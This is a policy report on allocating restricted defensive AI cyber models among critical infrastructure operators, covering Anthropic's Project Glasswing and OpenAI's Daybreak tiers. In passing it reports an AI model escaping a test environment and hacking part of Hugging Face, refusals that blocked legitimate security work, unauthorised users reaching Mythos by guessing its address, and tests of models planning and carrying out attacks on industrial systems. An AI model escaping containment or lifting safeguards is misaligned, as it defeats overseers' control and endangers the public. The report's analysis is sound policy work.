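# Who should allocate scarce defensive AI among critical infrastructure operators

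## Defensive AI, why it is scarce, and who might ration it

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would quickly harm many people: electricity, drinking water, hospitals, banking, and telephone and internet networks. An operator is an organisation that runs one of these services, such as a water utility or a bank. Every operator depends on software, and most software contains mistakes. Some of those mistakes, called security flaws or vulnerabilities, let an outsider read data or take control of a machine.

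In 2026 AI models became so good at finding security flaws that their developers stopped offering everyone the same model. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave its Mythos Preview model to roughly 50 chosen organisations in April, a step it described in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI and Google also hold back some of their strongest cyber capabilities. The difficulty for all three companies is that attack and defence require the same skill, so a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's records system can help either the hospital or an attacker.

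Defensive AI consists of AI models used to find, rank and fix security flaws or to detect attacks, together with the computing power and engineers that come with them. There is not enough of it to meet every operator's needs at once, so someone decides which operators get it, in what order and on what conditions. This report calls whoever makes those decisions the allocator, whether or not they hold that title.

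### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A hypothetical water utility shows where defensive AI can help. Its control room runs a vendor's program that displays tank levels and switches pumps on and off. A few lines of the program copy each incoming network message into memory without checking its length, so an attacker who sends a carefully composed, over-long message can make the computer run commands of their choosing.

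The first step is discovery, in which a model reads the program's source code, finds the missing check and reports it. This requires access to the source code, which for purchased software is usually held by the vendor. That matters a good deal for rationing, because a vendor with a strong model can repair one program for every utility that runs it. A utility with the same model can examine its own settings, scripts and network connections, but can seldom rewrite the vendor's product. Many of the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June maintain code that many other organisations rely on.

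The flaw the model reports is still only suspected, because another part of the program may already reject over-long messages. To confirm it, a researcher builds a working attack, called an exploit, and tries it on a test copy. Developers are wary of opening this step to everyone because the exploit could also be used in a real attack. *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) describes a restricted model that OpenAI trained to find and validate exploitable flaws within limits that the researcher sets. General-purpose models carry restrictions that can also block legitimate security work, as Shao (2026) notes in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. If a scan finds two hundred suspected flaws, someone must also rank them. OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, are connecting their tools to help security teams rank flaws and test fixes before release,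 according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026).

The next step is the patch, a corrected version of the program. A model can draft it, and many of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos Preview for this. The vendor's engineers check that the patch fixes the flaw and that the pumps still switch. Meanwhile, the people who know of the flaw may agree to an embargo, a period in which only chosen parties know of it, so that the patch is ready before the flaw becomes public. Once the vendor publishes the patch, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and see where the flaw was. A utility that has not yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before.

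Installation is often the slow part. The utility has to notice that it runs the affected version, choose a time when the pumps can run unmonitored, install the patch and check that everything came back. Pumps, valves and breakers run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Testing or upgrading these computers can disrupt services that operators must keep running, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), and even unexpected network traffic can cause trouble. Remediation is all the work from confirming a flaw to installing the fix on the affected systems, and the utility is no safer from the flaw until the fix is installed.

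Defensive AI also has uses outside this sequence. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security professionals access to the company's models, and its defensive tier is for reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents.

### Four kinds of scarcity

An operator may lack computing power, skilled staff, permission to use a restricted model, or the capacity to install fixes on equipment it cannot easily stop. A scheme that relieves one of these shortages may do nothing for the others.

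In April 2026, the obvious shortage was permission to use defensive AI. By December, the need for permission affects only part of the security work. On 9 November, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone may use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security work must apply to a verification programme. Both versions cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $40 per million written.

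OpenAI divides access by task. Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier, gives approved users general models such as GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red, for simulated attacks and similar work, gives access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI opened to eligible AWS customers on 1 December (OpenAI, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, will go to eligible customers first and that OpenAI has given no date or price for general release. Shao reports that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through a programme called Fairwind.

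Access to AI that can find flaws in code and draft patches is no longer scarce. An operator or vendor can buy Fable 5.2 today, and Anthropic also offers Claude Security, which scans a codebase and suggests patches using the company's public models. Operators still need permission to use a model that will readily build exploits or stage a full mock attack. This limit affects a large bank with its own attack team, and JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models for this sort of testing. The limit probably matters much less to a small water utility with no such team.

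Operators have to pay for the computing power they use. At Fable's price, reading ten million tokens of code once, or roughly a million lines, costs $80, but a serious search requires many passes and a lot of written output. Developers have begun to subsidise these costs. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services worldwide, under the name *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In December it added up to $25 million in AWS credits, which expire on 31 March 2027. At $50,000 for each eligible customer, the credits can cover at most 500 customers. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber tools. If OpenAI's $1 billion were divided among 200,000 of them, each would get $5,000. So even where anyone may buy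 the model, someone has to decide who gets the subsidies.

Skilled staff are harder to find, and better models can worsen the shortage before they ease it, because people have to deal with every flaw the models find. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, as saying that the technology industry logged 18,000 new vulnerabilities in all of 2020 and that about that many now arrive each month. Anthropic said as early as June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. OpenAI and AWS are forming a joint team of engineers to work directly with customers.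 This is the right kind of help, but an engineer, unlike a model, can be at only one utility at a time.

Operators' limited capacity to install fixes is the shortage that a developer can do least to relieve. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) describes a November report in which the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called for protection for old and unpatchable equipment and more money for under-resourced operators. The coalition cited a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. An operator that cannot run its plant by hand for long has little time to recover from a failed upgrade.

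Some attacks don't depend on a software flaw. Since at least March 2026, US agencies have been tracking a group, which they believe is linked to Iran, that attacks programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery, in government facilities, water systems and energy. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the attackers use the vendor's legitimate configuration software and need no exploit. Even the best flaw-finding model would not have prevented these attacks, but an engineer who noticed that outsiders could reach the controllers might have.

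### What AI can do to power and water systems

How much the rationing matters depends partly on what attackers can do with AI. Obscurity used to give operational technology some protection, because attacking it took specialist knowledge and effort that deterred many hackers. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), security experts say that AI is now lowering that barrier dramatically, while also giving defenders capabilities they never had. Two pieces of research from October 2026 quantify how AI helps attackers.

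Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Its researchers gave the models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Sabin reports that three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers classed as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The setup around the models was fairly simple, and a Frenos founder thought better supporting software could have raised the scores.

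These are only plans. The consultancy Booz Allen tested whether AI models could carry out an attack on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. Eight scenarios are not many, the tests did not take place in a working plant, and both companies sell security services. Still, the results together indicate that some models can plan such an attack reliably and some can carry one out under test conditions.

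The Frenos figures for open-weight models matter most for rationing, because anyone can download and run these models and no allocator can keep them from an attacker. The strongest American one succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, but the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2%, ahead of those three frontier models. An allocator would also want to know whether the three models near 90% are restricted or on general sale, but outsiders cannot tell because Frenos withheld all the names. Restricting a model can at best delay attackers' access to similar capabilities. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, starting in December 2026, and that they could release them without safeguards. If an allocator spends half a year perfecting its list, the list may no longer matter by the time it is ready.

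### The candidates

Developers make most of the allocation decisions at present. They hold the models, they know best what the models can do, and they can cut off a customer who misuses one. They know much less about which pumping station a city cannot do without. They are also choosing among organisations they hope to have as customers.

A sector regulator is a public body with legal authority over a sector's operators, such as a banking supervisor. It can order an operator to fix something, which no developer can do. The United States also assigns each sector a federal department, called its sector risk management agency, to help it manage its risks. That department may or may not regulate the sector. The US government has already intervened in access to defensive AI. In June 2026 Anthropic restored Mythos to selected organisations only after the government gave permission, as Moon (2026)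 reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Two terms for such arrangements come from an executive order of 2 June. A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and a trusted partner is an organisation outside government that receives such a model before general release.

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) pass threat warnings among the operators of one sector, and their members usually run them. The National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs* has 26 entries, from global finance to small rural broadband providers. WaterISAC's members include hundreds of utilities that serve more than 221 million people, mostly in the United States. An ISAC knows its members and has their trust, but if it rationed defensive AI, it might neglect operators that never joined.

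Response teams (CERTs or CSIRTs) handle security incidents and coordinate the disclosure of flaws for a country or a community. Ukraine's national team, CERT-UA, dealt with nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, according to OpenAI, which is offering the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak for civilian defence. Such a team can see who is under attack now, which a list of important operators does not show. A sharing centre can also be a response team, as the one for American research and education networks is.

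A sector coordinating council is a US industry body that represents one infrastructure sector in planning with the federal government. It could say on behalf of its whole sector which operators matter most, but it may need a partner to deliver help. The defence industry's council, for example, relies on the sector's sharing centre as its administrative and operational arm.

### Five decisions and five questions

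No single candidate has to do everything, because "allocating" covers five separate decisions.

1. Which capability to restrict. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so Anthropic is really restricting what the model will do for a given user. If a developer draws the line too broadly, operators wait for permission to do harmless work. If it draws the line too narrowly, attackers get exploits.
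2. How to rank operators. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A measure like that favours large vendors and national networks. A hospital that serves one valley will never reach it, however badly it needs help.
3. Whom to vet. An operator can be vital and still be a poor custodian of a dangerous model. Anthropic makes new partners meet its security requirements before they get access, which is sensible, but a rule of that kind can shut out the operators with the weakest defences.
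4. How to deliver help. The allocator can hand over a login, a credit, an engineer or simply the finished patch. A utility with two computer staff may have no use for the login.
5. Who hears complaints. A hospital that an allocator has turned down, or a vendor that learned of a flaw too late, needs someone with the power to change the decision, and preferably not the person who made it.

A developer could decide what to restrict, while a regulator ranks the operators and a sharing centre delivers the help. Several bodies have already made such decisions, some about AI models and others about older scarce goods, such as early warnings and information about undisclosed flaws. Their records can be compared by asking who chose the recipients, what rule they used, who was left out, what the scheme achieved, and who was accountable for the result. Where possible, achievements should be measured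 by fixes installed rather than flaws found.

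## Project Glasswing: Anthropic chooses the organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at breaking into software for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners given access, besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but the announcement does not name them. Of the eleven partners, only JPMorgan Chase is an operator of critical infrastructure in the ordinary sense. The Linux Foundation supports open-source code, and the rest sell software, chips, security products or cloud services.

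Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which would be $2 million each if split evenly among 50 organisations. Several of the partners could easily have paid for their own usage. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, about three times the current price of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose maintainers would have to deal with much of what the model found.

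The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in the open-source code they depend on. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Some came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic admitted had not been well represented at first. Insurance Journal reported that the company declined to name the new members and that the European Union's cybersecurity body would get access. A few other names have since become public, including the Japanese group Hitachi. But outsiders cannot check who most of the roughly 200 members are, or why Anthropic picked them.

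### A measure that favours suppliers

The closest Anthropic has come to publishing a selection rule is its June estimate that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Alongside the estimate, it said that a successful attack on any partner's codebase could be catastrophic. The estimate describes organisations Anthropic had already chosen rather than setting a threshold for entry, and "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic published no method and no figures for individual partners. It also did not define "affect", so someone whose password leaks might count the same as someone who has no drinking water for a week.

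Because the 100-million-person threshold applies to a codebase, a supplier can count everyone its customers serve, while an operator can count only the people it serves itself. Suppose that 2,000 water utilities run the same pump-control program and each serves 60,000 people. An attack that works on the vendor's code could affect 120 million people, so the vendor passes the threshold. Each utility reaches 60,000 people, or 0.06% of the threshold, although its pumps are the ones that would stop. No American water utility could come close, since 100 million people is nearly a third of the country.

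Choosing suppliers is quite a good rule for deciding who should look for flaws, since one repair by the supplier serves all 2,000 utilities. Anthropic made the same argument in May. It has only a few dozen places to give away, and giving them to suppliers probably gets the most flaws corrected per place.

But the number of people downstream doesn't show whether the utilities can install the fix, or how much difference the model would make to each recipient. A company with 100 million users often has a large security team, while a small maker of industrial controllers may have almost none. Large teams still gained a great deal from the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude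 model. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a controller maker, so it's unclear which of the two would have been the better use of a place.

### The operators and the agency left outside

Companies that provide operational technology complained within weeks. They and their industry groups pressed for access at roundtables and listening sessions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*. One person familiar with the discussions said the people deciding on access "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest regulated water utilities in the United States, was among several organisations that met the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, to discuss Mythos and AI threats more broadly.

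The article relies on four anonymous people, whose second-hand remarks are weak evidence of how Anthropic made its choice. The complaint itself holds up, because Anthropic conceded in June that power and water had little representation. The omission is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own measure, since makers of industrial controllers are suppliers too, and their code runs in a great many plants. That spring, Iranian-backed hackers were attacking equipment from one of these makers, Rockwell Automation.

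Hospitals had a similar complaint. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, said healthcare appeared to be absent from the partner list. He wanted AI developers to bring in health systems and the companies that write their software. He said that hospitals depend heavily on other companies' software and on old platforms, and that many have thin or negative margins.

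Other hospital executives in the same article focused on patches. Brent Lamm of UNC Health in North Carolina hoped that vendors would find problems and send updates quickly, and his staff had begun to warn clinical teams about maintenance at shorter notice than usual. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health pointed out that healthcare relies on some old platforms that will never be patched. For these hospitals, access for their main software vendor, along with some warning of upcoming patches, might have been more useful than access of their own. Anthropic initially made such warnings difficult by requiring partners to sign nondisclosure agreements, but it later let them share their findings with other organisations.

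The most surprising absence was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps secure infrastructure such as banks and power plants. On 21 April, Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* that CISA did not have the model. The National Security Agency, an intelligence service, was using it, and a testing centre in the Commerce Department was reportedly trying it out. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. Security teams at infrastructure companies have often relied on CISA to decide which problems to deal with first, so the agency had to advise them on Mythos without being able to test it.

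It is not clear that Anthropic was to blame for leaving CISA out. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the Trump administration was negotiating over which civilian agencies would get access. Neither CISA nor Anthropic would comment. Still, if a developer's list can omit the one agency whose job is to advise all the operators, someone needs to check the list for such gaps before it takes effect.

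### Anthropic's reasons for starting with so few

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of a model like Mythos Preview, so every additional user was a risk. It also argued that giving the most important defenders early access would let them repair their software before other developers released similar models.

A breach on the day of the launch weakened the safety argument. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group that talked on a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview by guessing its web address. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.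 Its members had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but they had used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

The weak point was a contractor's computing environment, not one of the chosen partners, so the episode gives no reason to prefer Cisco to a water company as a recipient. It does support limiting the number of places from which anyone can reach the model, and therefore some kind of short list. It also counts against the assumption that a developer is a safe custodian simply because it built the model.

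In August, Anthropic took a middle course between a short list and open release. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest case is a user who can type instructions to the model directly, and that the danger is much lower if the user can receive only a particular product, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic therefore began to use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in its Claude Security scanner for business customers, and started work with security companies to build it into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital with such a tool gets the suggested patch but can't ask the model for an exploit.

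Anthropic says it needed time to develop the safeguards behind this arrangement, which is plausible. But once a developer can share the model's results without sharing the model, the safety argument justifies limiting who may use the model directly, and is a much weaker reason to limit which organisations get help.

The argument for giving chosen defenders a head start depends on how they used it. If they found thousands of flaws but fixed few, early access added little safety, and the other operators went without access for little benefit.

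### Thousands of flaws, and an uncertain number of fixes

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical. That count comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and fewer than half of the respondents disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

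This gap stems from the launch terms. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the vulnerabilities fixed, so far as it could disclose them. It asked partners to share information "to the extent they're able". The May update gives the total number of flaws partners had found but not the number they had fixed. Some secrecy is necessary because details of an unfixed flaw help attackers, but a count of fixes would not, and Anthropic could have required partners to report one as a condition of receiving credits.

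Indirect evidence suggests that some partners fixed many flaws. In *Disclosed CVEs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) that notable organisations disclosed in June. That was roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Vendors commonly publish an entry when they have a patch ready, so the increase suggests a burst of repairs. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. It is harder to tell how many of the 33,000 were fixed, because companies often publish nothing when they correct their own internal systems.

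Open-source software is the part of Project Glasswing that outsiders can follow. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those it rated high or critical, and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

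Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A few had asked the company to slow down.

By November the 90 days had passed for everything in that first batch. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, went through the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks these findings and published the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the full breakdown as of 2 November.

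| Status of the suspected flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Not yet listed individually in the ledger | 30,617 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Total | 37,966 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws reported to them, and about 0.6% of Anthropic's total findings. The first figure is fairer because maintainers cannot correct a flaw that nobody has told them about, but it is still very low. The trend is worse. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked only 15 more as fixed.

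VulnCheck's headline figure of 217 fixes comes from a ledger that, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, covers only the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. It is not the total for Project Glasswing, because it excludes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own software. It may also be incomplete for open source, since VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. Late updates could therefore explain part of the shortfall, but probably not a gap of several thousand.

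The remaining cause is a shortage of people. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The new service, OSS Scanner, offers free scans to projects that sign up and sends them the reports without a human check.

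This moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that a huge number of other programs use, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, with nine still to assess. Each mistaken report takes up a maintainer's time. Curl is only one project, but its results are far below the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic's ledger showed for its findings overall.

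Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced. This could be because the patches arrived in time or because attackers had easier ways in.

"Fixed" in the ledger means that a maintainer has corrected the code, not that a hospital or a power company has installed the correction. Anthropic has published no count of installations. The project gave operators outside it a larger supply of patches, but also more work and more of the dangerous intervals between a patch's release and its installation.

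### Passing the choice to security and engineering firms

Anthropic's own verdict in October was not triumphant. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, says that the partners uncovered many vulnerabilities but that the reduction in risk has not yet been sufficient. On 8 October, as part of that mission, the company started the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which is aimed at operational technology. It has eleven founding partners:

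- the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC;
- the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks;
- the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation.

Anthropic supplies these firms with its frontier models, on-site engineers and research on current threats. Sabin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the firms use this support to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. A water utility in this arrangement doesn't have to apply to Anthropic or learn to run a model, because its usual security contractor brings the better tools and perhaps an extra engineer.

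For delivery, this programme improves on Glasswing. The contractor's staff are more likely than Anthropic's to know which machines in a plant cannot stop and whom to ask before touching them. Rockwell can correct the software in its own controllers for every plant that uses them, so the programme applies the argument for helping suppliers to the sector that Glasswing at first left out. However, Sabin notes that it is unclear how the firms will test and install fixes without disrupting a utility's service. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic is starting with a small group of firms to learn what works, and after two months it is too early to judge the programme by its fixes.

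The programme also changes who chooses the operators, because Anthropic picks the firms, which then decide which operators to help. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, reports that Anthropic described the eleven firms as companies that operators already rely on. This is true of operators that can afford them, but a town water utility that has never hired Dragos or Deloitte has no obvious way into the programme, however much residents depend on it for drinking water.

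Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing, or whether the firms get the models free. Unless Anthropic sets another rule, the firms will presumably serve their existing customers first, starting with those that have the largest contracts. Help would then be allocated by ability to pay, although nobody would have decided that it should be. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring each firm to assign some of its engineers' time to operators that are not its customers, and to publish how many sites it reached and how many fixes it installed there.

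StateScoop reported in June that Anthropic would give up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments through a separate scheme, with some places for special districts that run power or water services. The credits are for Anthropic's publicly available models, so they help with costs but do not change which organisations can use its restricted models.

### Where an excluded operator could complain

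A utility that Anthropic left out in April had no formal way to appeal. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through an existing programme, but the launch announcement offered no such route to utilities or hospitals. Without a published threshold or a full list of members, the utility could not show that it qualified or that a less important organisation had got in. A legal challenge would probably not have helped much, because a private company is generally free to turn down a customer.

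An operator that was left out could lobby, as the operational technology companies did. Power and water organisations joined in June, which may mean that the lobbying worked, although Anthropic had said in May that it planned to expand anyway. Lobbying suits an operator the size of American Water, which can get a meeting with a White House office. But the White House also opposed an earlier expansion, and its ability to block new members does little to help a hospital that wants to join.

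An appeal matters more because Anthropic is a business with customers and competitors, and it can gain from its choice of partners. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The Council on Foreign Relations called Glasswing an "elite and limited commercial consortium" and noted the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival. The June expansion came within days of Anthropic's confidential filing to sell shares to the public. None of this shows that commercial interest decided who got in, and there is a strong enough case on other grounds for starting with the makers of widely used software. But a hospital that suspected favouritism could raise the matter only with Anthropic itself.

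Anthropic seems to have recognised the difficulty. Its launch announcement suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body of private and public organisations might be ideal for running such projects. In October it instead moved Glasswing's members into its own Cyber Verification Program. Small utilities had no way to apply in April, but Todd reports that infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, may now apply for the programme's lowest tier, and that Anthropic reviews applicants for the top tier together with the US government.

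## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: defenders apply and are verified

OpenAI took a broader approach than Anthropic, which had invited its first partners into Project Glasswing a week earlier. OpenAI planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had started earlier that year. Defenders apply, OpenAI checks who they are and what the work is for, and those it approves get a model that refuses fewer security requests.

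A developer that verifies applicants has to judge whether they are who they claim to be and whether it can trust them with the model. It doesn't have to judge which organisations matter most, as it would if it selected them itself. A hospital that passes has shown that it is a safe customer, but not that it needs help more than other hospitals do.

### What approval unlocks

OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak Access, and since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI normally uses a separate system to screen out requests that look dangerous, and it also trains its models to refuse some requests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the screening, which had been interfering with legitimate work such as investigating a break-in, but keeps the trained refusals.

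OpenAI compared the levels of access using requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with the screening on and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for this work and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

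By late November, OpenAI had arranged access as follows.

| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Any customer | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments that OpenAI approves | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses that OpenAI approves separately | Fewer refusals on newer general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
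| Red with a further approval | Some Red members | GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue is probably enough for most operators. In one of OpenAI's tests, which scored models on finding flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, apparently because it sometimes wrote less detailed reports. Blue's drawback is that OpenAI's newest general models keep their standard safeguards unless the member also has Red.

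At the top level, OpenAI again chooses who gets access. It released GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of Red customers (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). OpenAI's access rules describe the security setup these customers need, but not how the company chooses among Red members that have it.

### Checks, monitoring and withdrawal

An individual applicant needs a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key (a small physical device used for signing in). An organisation fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the named contact to verify the business. OpenAI then makes its own checks, and the factors it lists are identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor brings back some of the ranking that verification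 was meant to avoid, because it favours a security company that protects 5,000 customers over a water utility that protects only itself.

After admitting a member, OpenAI monitors their use for signs of abuse. With GPT-6 Cyber, it also checks more often when someone makes a high-risk request, and watches for the model itself breaking rules. OpenAI has reason to do this because during the summer its models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and code. A similar escape inside a utility could let an AI agent move from the office network to the pump controls.

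Members have already objected to the monitoring once. In late October OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. After they complained, OpenAI's safety lead told Johnson that they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. An operator has good reason to want those assurances in writing, since its sessions could reveal most of its weaknesses.

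As of August, OpenAI's terms for organisations let it suspend or end a member's access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". Individuals lose access if they no longer have a qualifying hardware key, and must reapply with no promise of approval. OpenAI needs to be able to cut off a hijacked account at once, but an operator that builds its defences around the model has no assurance of keeping access during an attack.

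### A small water utility applies

Suppose a town-owned water utility serves 9,000 people. It has a manager, four plant operators and a computer contractor who comes in two days a month, but nobody who works on security. The manager reads about Daybreak and decides to apply.

Applicants state on OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form whether they are a government entity. The utility is a government entity, so it may fall under a separate government track. Under the August terms, that track covers approved government missions, government environments and "government-validated protected infrastructure". The terms do not specify who validates the infrastructure.

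The manager may next have to describe the utility's cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. A truthful answer would be that the utility has no such capabilities and wants the model to suggest what work to do. If the manager exaggerates, the false answer is a material breach of the contract.

The town's lawyer then reads the terms. If someone misuses the utility's access and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the utility has to cover them, without the usual limits on a customer's liability. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt, so the lawyer has to find out whether the town is one of them. A privately owned utility of the same size would have to accept the risk.

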